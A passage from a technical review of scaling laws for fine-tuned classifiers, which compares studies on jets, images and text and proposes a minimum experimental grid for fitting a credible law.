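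Many developers have a fixed set of labelled examples and train on it repeatedly. Vigl and colleagues tested this case by training on small sets of jets until the validation loss stopped falling. All models above a certain size reached about the same loss, and this size grew as F^0.47. By contrast, the studies by Hernandez and by Fu and Zhan found that pretrained models kept improving with size on a fixed amount of fine-tuning data. A developer who relies on a law for classifiers trained from scratch could therefore choose too small a model for fine-tuning.

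These splits also assume that labelled data costs nothing apart from the compute needed to train on it. Vigl proposes a fuller cost:

total cost = 6NF + kF + mN

Here k is the cost of producing each example, and m is the cost per parameter of running the finished model. When people have to write the labels, k is large, and the best split moves towards a larger model and fewer examples. When the finished model is used heavily, m is large, which favours a smaller model.

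### A sweep of pretraining budgets

In the jet studies so far, F was the only amount of data that varied. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) varied model size and the amount of pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models. They pretrained Transformers to sort jets into 210 classes, using a collection of about 1.06 billion jets. The main experiment covered 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, with ten budgets from 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^18 operations. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and kept the best run.

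The pretraining loss is a classification loss because pretraining was supervised. Fitting the Hoffmann formula to it gave α = 0.225 and β = 0.059, so the best model size grows as C^0.21 and the number of jets as C^0.79. The exponent for model size ranges from 0.17 to 0.30, mainly because α is uncertain.

The team later trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formula, and the formula's predictions were all within 0.7% of the measured pretraining loss. This is good evidence that a supervised classification loss can follow a predictable law over a wide range of compute.

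According to the formula, the best model for the full collection has at most 100,000 parameters. The team compares this with about 50 million under the rule for text. That figure matches 20 jets per parameter, but each jet has about 47 tokens, so 20 tokens per parameter would give 2.5 billion parameters and an even larger gap between jets and text than the team suggests. The team hypothesizes that a particle may carry less information than a word, so a small model can absorb the information in many particles.

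The team then replaced the output layer of all 141 models and fine-tuned every parameter on two tasks: distinguishing top-quark jets from ordinary jets, and quark jets from gluon jets. They fine-tuned each model five times with the same settings. On both tasks, models with lower pretraining loss reached lower classification loss.

This gives some support for using the pretraining split for these classifiers. But the models covered a 100,000-fold range of compute, and a strong trend over that range can hide differences between models with the same budget. The two tasks were also close to the pretraining task, which already included top-quark, quark and gluon classes. The team reported each run's best test result during fine-tuning, which makes the losses look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

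These experiments provide almost everything needed to measure the best split for a fine-tuned classifier. The 136 models form an isoFLOP grid in N and D, and the team measured each model's fine-tuned loss. However, they plotted that loss against pretraining loss and fitted their formula only to pretraining loss. Plotting fine-tuned loss against model size at each compute budget would show whether the same model size minimizes both losses, at least for supervised pretraining on jets.

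### Image classifiers

Research on images has compared pretraining budgets by downstream results more extensively, but it uses error rates instead of classification loss. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) pretrained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion labelled images. They measured error on ImageNet both after fine-tuning the whole model on the full training set and after training only a linear classifier on ten images per class (10-shot).

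For both measures, the lowest error at each level of compute was close to

error = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that remains at very large scale, and d reflects that even a model with almost no training gets some answers right. The formula has no term for model size, so it cannot give the best split. But the individual runs show why the split matters. The smallest model eventually stopped improving, even with more images. The 10-shot error of a much larger model, L/16, did not fall below 27% with 30 million distinct images but reached 19% with more.

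Zhai and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, training a larger model for fewer steps is better. In the 10-shot test, the small Ti/16 model needed nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same error, but only about 20 times as many after full fine-tuning.

That difference could reverse the choice between the two models. L/16 has over 50 times as many parameters, so each image takes roughly 50 times as much compute. L/16 therefore needed about half as much compute as Ti/16 to reach the same error in the 10-shot test, but about 2.5 times as much after full fine-tuning. This rough calculation applies only to error rates that Ti/16 can reach, and a developer who wants a lower error has to use a larger model. Still, it suggests that full fine-tuning reduces the advantage of larger models, and that 10-shot tests may favour models larger than is optimal for fine-tuning.

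Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, did estimate how the best model size grows, using 10-shot ImageNet error. They optimised three dimensions of the model: its depth, its width and the width of its feed-forward layers. For each dimension x and amount of compute t, they fitted

error = P × x^(−a) + (Q × x^b + R) × t^(−c) + E

Increasing x reduces the first term because the model has more capacity, but increases the second because a larger model trains on fewer images with the same compute. The error is lowest when x grows as t^(c/(a+b)). The exponent was 0.45 for depth, 0.22 for width and 0.60 for the feed-forward layers.

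When the team enlarged all three dimensions together, the number of parameters rose about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute (C). Model size therefore grows as about C^0.40, and the number of images as about C^0.60. The 0.40 exponent depends partly on the team's decision to divide each increase in compute equally among the three dimensions, and they acknowledge that another division might work better.

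The three exponents barely changed when the team used 5 or 25 labelled images per class instead of 10, although other constants in the formula did change. The exponents were also similar (0.49 for depth, 0.25 for width and 0.62 for the feed-forward layers) when the team measured the text loss on captioning and answering questions about images. But among small models, the best shape for classification differed from the best one for these text tasks. Models for different tasks may therefore need to grow at the same rate but start from different sizes.

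To test their method, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a model for the budget that an earlier team had used to pretrain ViT-g/14, which has over a billion parameters. The new model was less than half the size and processed 2.5 times as many images:

| Model | Parameters | Images processed | ImageNet accuracy, fine-tuned | ImageNet accuracy, 10-shot | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
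| SoViT-400m/14 | 428 million | 40 billion | 90.3% | 84.1% | 43.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1.01 billion | 16 billion | 90.2% | 84.0% | 44.8 |

The smaller and larger models were practically equal at classification, which suggests that performance changes little with model size near the optimum. The smaller model also had a better shape, so the comparison does not show that 428 million parameters is the best size. The larger model did better on segmentation, which involves outlining and labelling everything in a picture, so the best size at a given budget can differ between tasks.

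These image results are the closest available measurement of a compute-optimal pretraining split for classification, but the exponent of 0.40 comes from the error of linear classifiers on frozen models. The team fine-tuned too few of the models to draw isoFLOP curves. Pretraining also used labels, as it did in the jet studies.

### Text classifiers

There is much less evidence for text. In *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025) drew an isoFLOP curve for ladder side tuning, a fine-tuning method that leaves a pretrained model unchanged and trains a small network beside it. The small network takes in the model's activations at several layers. The researchers attached side networks of different sizes to a 14-billion-parameter model and measured text-prediction loss on French dialogue, rather than classification loss.

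Loss was still falling when the side network became too large for the graphics card's 32 GB of memory. This is partly because the method uses about 2N + 6n operations per token, where N is the size of the frozen model and n is the size of the side network. With N at 14 billion, the side network would need about 4.7 billion parameters to account for half the compute. Below that size, enlarging it hardly reduces the amount of text the developer can process with the same compute, so a larger side network is nearly always better. The result gives little information about how large the pretrained model should be.

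Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two ordinary classification tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing. They fitted the error rate as a power of fine-tuning compute and found exponents of 0.09 to 0.15 for ladder tuning. The 95% interval for each of these exponents includes zero, so the fits establish neither how fast the error falls with compute nor the best split.

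None of the larger studies by Tay, Zhang, Springer and their colleagues plotted isoFLOP curves of fine-tuned classification loss with N and D varied in pretraining. Springer and colleagues came closest, but they used only three model sizes, which is too few to locate a minimum reliably.

Such an experiment need not take much compute. Uslu, Nachman and Ré trained each model in their main sweep on a single graphics card. At their largest sweep budget, 3 × 10^18 operations, Hoffmann's fitted constants imply that the best text model has about 130 million parameters and is trained on 3.8 billion tokens. Researchers could also fine-tune the models from an existing isoFLOP study of pretraining loss. They would need several fine-tuning runs per model, because the differences near the optimum are small, and several budgets, because models below a certain size may give a misleading exponent, as Froch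 and colleagues found for jets.

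## Fitting a formal law to classification results

A scaling law has to predict results outside the tested range, so even a full set of isoFLOP measurements would not amount to one. A law for dividing compute also has to separate the effect of model size from the effect of pretraining tokens. Several formulas can closely fit the same few points and still imply very different ways to divide compute.

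### Two laws for the same four losses

Suppose a team pretrains a model of fixed size on 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of text, fine-tunes each version in the same way, and measures classification losses of 0.450, 0.394, 0.348 and 0.311. Two formulas describe these results:

With a floor: loss = 0.15 + 0.30 × D^(−0.30)

Without a floor: loss = 0.448 × D^(−0.179)

| Units of text | Measured loss | Law with a floor | Law without a floor |
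|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.350 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.309 |
| 16 | – | 0.281 | 0.273 |
| 64 | – | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| 512 | – | 0.196 | 0.147 |

Both laws fit every measurement to within 0.003. Researchers often judge a fit by R², the share of the variation in the results that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The law without a floor has an R² of 0.999, so this test would not rule it out. But at 512 units, its predicted loss is a quarter lower than that of the law with a floor, and already below 0.15. Under the law with a floor, no amount of text would bring the loss down to 0.15.

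The choice also affects how a developer should split compute between model size and data. If the exponent for model size is 0.34, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a developer with 100 times the compute should build a model 8.7 times as large when the data exponent is 0.30, but only 4.9 times as large when it is 0.18.

Repeating the same four experiments is an inefficient way to decide between the laws. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the team would need about 100 runs at each point to reduce the standard error to 0.001, half the largest gap between the two curves in that range. At 512 units the gap is 0.049, so a single run would probably be enough, unless the loss had started to rise again by then, as it can in overtrained models.

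### Nine tasks and eight small encoders

In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) tried to fit scaling laws to individual fine-tuned language tasks. They pretrained encoders with about 10,000 to 85 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each encoder on nine tasks, with five random seeds per task.

For each task, they fitted a power law without a floor to the error of eight models, the largest of which had 6.3 million parameters. They used the fit to predict the score of the 85-million-parameter model, which has the same dimensions as BERT-Base. Error is one minus the task's usual score, which is accuracy for most of the classification tasks.

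| Task | Training examples | R² | R² without the smallest model | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| MNLI | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.961 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.876 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 0.951 | 0.906 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| RACE | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.974 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.820 | 30.5 | 36.9 |
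| SQuAD 2.0 | 130,319 | 0.797 | 0.917 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.849 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.669 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

SQuAD 1.1 is the version of the reading test in which every question has an answer. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions about a passage. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

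Pretraining loss followed a power law with an R² above 0.99. The fine-tuned results were far less regular, and on BoolQ the larger models did not consistently beat the smaller ones. Where R² was at least 0.95, the prediction for the largest model was within 3% of its score. Ivgi and colleagues suggest this R² threshold as a rule of thumb for trusting a law.

A fit with a low R² can still predict well. The BoolQ prediction was off by only 1% because most of the models scored close to 62%, the score a classifier gets by always giving the more common answer. When scores barely change with model size, almost any line fitted to them will predict the next one, but we learn little from that prediction about whether size helps.

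The largest model did better than predicted on seven of the nine tasks, although its pretraining loss was slightly higher than expected from the smaller models. A developer who extrapolated pretraining loss and task scores separately would have been slightly too optimistic about the loss and too pessimistic about most of the scores.

These laws cannot give a compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens, because Ivgi and colleagues deliberately varied only model size. They pretrained each model until its loss stopped improving, so the stopping rule determined the number of tokens. The rule stopped some models too early, at a loss above the fitted line, and these models reached the line when the team trained them for longer.

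### Why some tasks fitted badly

All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had an R² below 0.85. Ivgi and colleagues suspect that the fit depends on the amount of labelled data and on how closely the task resembles filling in masked words. But SQuAD 2.0 had the most examples and one of the worst fits, so a large labelled dataset does not guarantee a good fit.

Small test sets may be part of the reason. MRPC has only 408 test examples, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for MNLI, which has 9,815. Models tested on the same examples share some of this error, so comparisons between them are more precise than these figures imply. However, the fit was good for SST-2, even though its test set has only 872 examples.

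The choice of score also affected the fit. When Ivgi and colleagues rescored the SQuAD 2.0 models on only the answerable questions, R² rose from 0.797 to 0.915. The models were the same, so the poorer fit on the full test came at least partly from how the test combines finding answers with recognising unanswerable questions.

Some models were too small for the task. On MRPC, only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance. Leaving out the one-layer model improved the fits for RACE, SQuAD 2.0 and MRPC, and cut the prediction error on RACE from 9.2% to 4.5%. On QNLI, however, leaving it out lowered R² from 0.965 to 0.876. Choosing which models to drop after seeing the results can make a weak law look strong, so a team should set the rule beforehand, for example by excluding every model within 5 points of chance.

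### Tuning each size separately

Most teams do not have time to find the best fine-tuning settings for every model, so they reuse one set. Ivgi and colleagues tested how this affects a scaling law by fitting it twice, first to results obtained with the settings normally used for BERT-Base, and then to results obtained after choosing the learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each model and task.

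On SQuAD 1.1, tuning each model separately raised R² from 0.830 to 0.998 and changed the exponent for model size from 0.30 to 0.22. Settings that suit BERT-Base hurt the performance of much smaller models, which makes the benefit of size look greater than it is. Increasing model size from 6.3 to 85 million parameters would reduce the error by 54% with an exponent of 0.30, but by 44% with an exponent of 0.22.

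Such a mistake would distort the split of compute. If α were overestimated, the developer would enlarge the model too slowly as the budget grew.

Tuning did not improve every fit. R² was slightly higher without tuning on SST-2 and RACE, and clearly higher on BoolQ. The reason to tune anyway is that each point should show how well a model of that size can perform, so a higher R² from badly tuned models does not mean the law is better.

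Settings also matter in pretraining, as the dispute between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents showed. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted the Hoffmann formula to models they had trained at many learning rates. The resulting law changed dramatically when they used a single learning rate throughout instead of the best rate for each model size and amount of text.

### The trouble with fitting loss

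Classification loss responds to small changes in the model's probabilities, which should make it easier to fit than accuracy, but a few examples can dominate it. Once a classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. It then also becomes more confident in its mistakes on new examples, so the held-out loss can rise while accuracy still improves.

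Suppose an MRPC classifier gives the true label of one test example a probability of one in a million. The loss on that example is 13.8 nats, which adds 0.034 to the average over 408 examples. In the worked example above, doubling the text from 4 to 8 units lowered the loss by 0.037, so one confident mistake could cancel almost all of that improvement. With 10,000 test examples, the same mistake would add only 0.0014.

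For this reason, Ivgi and colleagues tuned their models for the task score and based their main laws on it. In an appendix, they also fitted the lowest held-out loss that each model reached, and R² fell by more than 10% on average. The settings that give the best accuracy may not give the best loss, so this was not a fair test of whether classification loss follows a law. It does show that a team that tunes for accuracy and only records the loss can't expect the losses to fit a curve closely.

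### Random variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice gives different results, because the new output layer starts from random values and the examples come in a random order. To account for this, Ivgi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task with five seeds. Pretraining is also random, but they had the resources to pretrain only one model of each size. An unusually good or bad pretrained model would shift all five of its results on a task in the same direction.

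To allow for this, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling in two stages. They drew model sizes at random, with repeats, then drew runs from within each chosen size, and fitted a line to each of 1,000 such samples. The resulting intervals were much wider than those from resampling individual runs. For MRPC, the interval for the exponent ran from 0.03 to 0.09. At the low end, a model 13.5 times as large would make about 8% fewer errors, and at the high end 21% fewer.

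Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, used data on 485 published models to study how well scaling laws for pretraining loss predict the loss of larger models. They report that changing the seed can change the loss by up to 4%, which is also about the lowest prediction error to expect. A single unusual model can spoil a fit, and leaving out one model at a time did not identify it. They recommend using at least five models, preferably of different sizes, because adding a new size gives more information than adding another model of the same size.

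Variation of 4% would make it impossible to find the best split from single runs, because halving or doubling the optimal model size raises pretraining loss by only about 0.6% at a budget of 10^21 operations. But controlled experiments can be much less noisy than a collection of published models. The best-fitting formula in *Skaling* predicted the loss of held-out runs inside the tested range to within about 0.4%. Nobody has measured how much the classification loss of fine-tuned models varies across a comparable grid, which teams would need to know before choosing how many seeds to use.

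### Three variables and too few runs

A full law for fine-tuned classifiers has to cover model size, pretraining tokens and labelled data. Adding a penalty for labelled data to the Hoffmann formula gives seven constants to estimate, and a transfer gap would add another. Barnett tried to include model size but dropped it because collecting enough results would have cost too much. Even fitting a law to the remaining two variables took 150 runs for each source of text.

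Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50 per law. Only 28 of the 51 described how they fitted the curve, and most did not report any meaningful check of the law.

The range of tokens per parameter across the runs can matter as much as the number of runs. When Li and colleagues fitted a law only to models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum for large budgets was below 18, and when they used only models with at least 22, it was above 22. Most experiments on fine-tuned models start from heavily overtrained ones, so a law fitted to them could likewise overestimate how much training text is optimal.

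The fitting procedure can also change the resulting law. A computer usually fits the Hoffmann formula by improving an initial guess step by step, and different guesses can lead to different constants. Li and colleagues tried 4,500 starting points on their own models and got a law further from Hoffmann's than when they started from a single good guess. They also advise against taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, the method Ivgi and colleagues used, because it exaggerates errors at small values. For a classifier, the small values are the results at the largest scales, which matter most for prediction.

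### Checkpoints are not finished models

Saving checkpoints during one long run gives results for many values of D with little extra compute. But if the learning rate falls throughout the run, a curve drawn through the checkpoints mixes the effect of the falling learning rate with the effect of more text. Barnett's checkpoints, the OLMo-1B checkpoints and the checkpoints Zhang and colleagues used all have this problem.

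Choshen and colleagues nevertheless recommend using checkpoints. In their data, including them made predictions of pretraining loss substantially more accurate than using only the end of each run. Checkpoints from the very start of training were the main exception. For the OPT and Pythia families, leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Li and colleagues found that checkpoints only sometimes made their fits more stable.

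That advice is riskier for fine-tuned models. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the learning-rate schedule barely affects pretraining loss, though they acknowledge that a better formula might include it. But Yano and colleagues' experiments showed that the schedule can affect fine-tuned scores separately from pretraining loss. A checkpoint could therefore be a poor substitute for a finished model even if its pretraining loss fits the curve.

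To save compute, a team can take several models from one long run instead of training each from the beginning. They keep the learning rate constant for most of the run, copy the model at several points, and lower the rate to zero on each copy before fine-tuning it. Park and colleagues did something similar with UltraBERT. Copies made this way share a starting seed and most of their training text, so their results are not fully independent.

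### How often laws hold without fine-tuning

Researchers have done much more work on predicting the scores of models that haven't been fine-tuned, and they disagree about how well these predictions work. Lourie and colleagues examined how performance changed with pretraining loss on 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch.

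A trend in one study might not appear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two groups had both used and found marked differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's, perhaps because the groups used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, one group's models showed no trend because their pretraining losses were too close together, while the other group's models covered a wider range and did show one. BoolQ was also the task with the worst fit for Ivgi's fine-tuned encoders.

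The strongest reply comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained decoders with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy followed

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With four choices, for example, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60. The formula gives an S-shaped curve in which Q rises slowly at first, then rapidly, then gradually approaches 1.

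The team fitted the law to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

They also tried a more flexible curve with a bend in it. In one comparison across benchmarks, it fitted the smaller runs better than the simpler law did, with an average R² of 0.993 against 0.986. But as in the worked example, the better fit did not mean better predictions. The flexible curve's average error on the larger models was 2.0 points, against 1.5 for the simpler law.

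The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with one recipe on a fixed mixture of text, tested them on 12 well-known benchmarks, and fitted their law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that predictions become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Lourie and colleagues included many more tasks and did not select them for a clear trend. A developer can't assume that a new task will behave like one of the 12 benchmarks.

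For runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β. This is the Hoffmann formula without its constant term, so the same algebra would give the split of compute between parameters and tokens with the highest accuracy. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which were either larger or had 160 tokens per parameter.

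A formula like this would be a sensible starting point for modelling the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers, but it does not establish how their loss behaves. Q is the share of correct answers, not a probability that the model assigned, so −ln Q is not a cross-entropy loss, despite its similar form. Krajewski and colleagues caution that further training, such as instruction tuning, may change the results enough to require a different formula.

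### When model size and data interact

In the Hoffmann formula, more text removes the same number of nats from the loss whatever the size of the model. *Skaling* tests this assumption on pretraining loss by estimating how the benefit of more text changes with model size. If the two effects simply add up, the benefit should not change. It did change across the whole grid of runs, and increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate improvements. The paper's formula allows for this with one extra constant, k:

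L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Hoffmann formula. On the two main grids, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. Suppose k is 0.4 and the two terms in the brackets both equal 1. Halving either term lowers the loss by 0.143, while halving both lowers it by 0.320, more than twice as much.

The Hoffmann formula still fitted the middle of each grid well, with an R² of at least 0.992. Its errors were largest for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on little. On the grid of runs the Meta team trained itself, its average error for three much larger models was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula.

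The extra constant, k, makes the floor harder to estimate. On the Farseer runs, adding it reduced the fitted floor from 0.45 to 0.03. *Skaling* does not treat this as evidence that the true floor is close to zero. None of the models was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not distinguish a slowly shrinking penalty from a permanent one. The worked example had the same problem with four runs, and it remains here with hundreds.

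Changing the formula also changes the fitted values of α and β, and so the recommended split of compute between model size and data. On Farseer, the exponent for the best model size is 0.47 with the Hoffmann formula and 0.55 with the new one. With 100 times the compute, the best model is 8.7 times as large under the Hoffmann formula and 12.5 times as large under the new one.

The interaction was weaker in Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, where the fitted k was much closer to 1 and the new formula predicted about as well as the old one. Nobody has tested for an interaction in classification loss. Doing so would require varying D at several model sizes, because one sweep over N and another over D cannot reveal it.

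*Skaling* also describes a set of experiments that needs less compute. The team trained the smallest models on many amounts of text and models of various sizes on the smallest amount of text, leaving out the runs that combine large models with a lot of text. On the Farseer grid, the new formula kept most of its accuracy with about a tenth of the compute. This would be risky for classifiers, because the smallest models may not do better than chance on the task, and most of the experiments would then be uninformative.

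### A minimum design for a credible law

Fitting a credible law requires finished models that vary in both N and D. One possible grid has five model sizes and five amounts of text, each double the one before. The table gives the tokens per parameter for each of the 25 models.

| Model size | 0.4 billion tokens | 0.8 billion | 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
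| 20 million | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 40 million | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 80 million | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 160 million | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Models on a diagonal from bottom left to top right use the same compute, so each diagonal is an isoFLOP curve. The longest runs from 2.5 to 640 tokens per parameter, which extends well below and above the pretraining optimum. The team should choose every model's shape by the same rule, since shape can affect fine-tuned results as much as a large change in size.

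The team should pretrain each model with at least two seeds. It would then fine-tune each pretrained model at perhaps five learning rates, with three seeds per rate. It should use validation examples to choose the settings for loss and for accuracy separately, and report both measures on a separate test set of several thousand examples.

The team should test the law on some larger models and publish the law's predictions before training them. One large model would test only the predicted loss. Testing the predicted split of compute between parameters and data takes at least three models with the same compute, such as 160 million parameters with 12.8 billion tokens, 320 million with 6.4 billion, and 640 million with 3.2 billion. The law should predict how well each one classifies and which is best.

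With two pretraining seeds throughout, the whole experiment would take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, as much as training one model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. If each of the 840 fine-tuning runs processes 6 million tokens, together they would add only about 2%. Repeating them on the same pretrained models with a quarter and a sixteenth of the labels would add less than 1% more, and would show whether the best split changes with the third variable, the amount of labelled data.

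The team would also need to publish enough for others to check the fit. The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* covers the formula, the training set-up, how researchers collected their results, and the fitting method, including any results they left out. For classifiers, the list should also include the number of labelled examples, the number of passes through them, and the results for every seed.

An experiment of this size could detect only large errors in the law. The three larger models use 32 times the compute of those on the longest diagonal. Over that range, model-size exponents of 0.35 and 0.47 give optimal sizes that differ by a factor of only 1.5, which is less than the gap between neighbouring models. To tell such exponents apart, researchers would need a wider range of compute or more closely spaced model sizes, with enough seeds to measure the small differences near the optimum.
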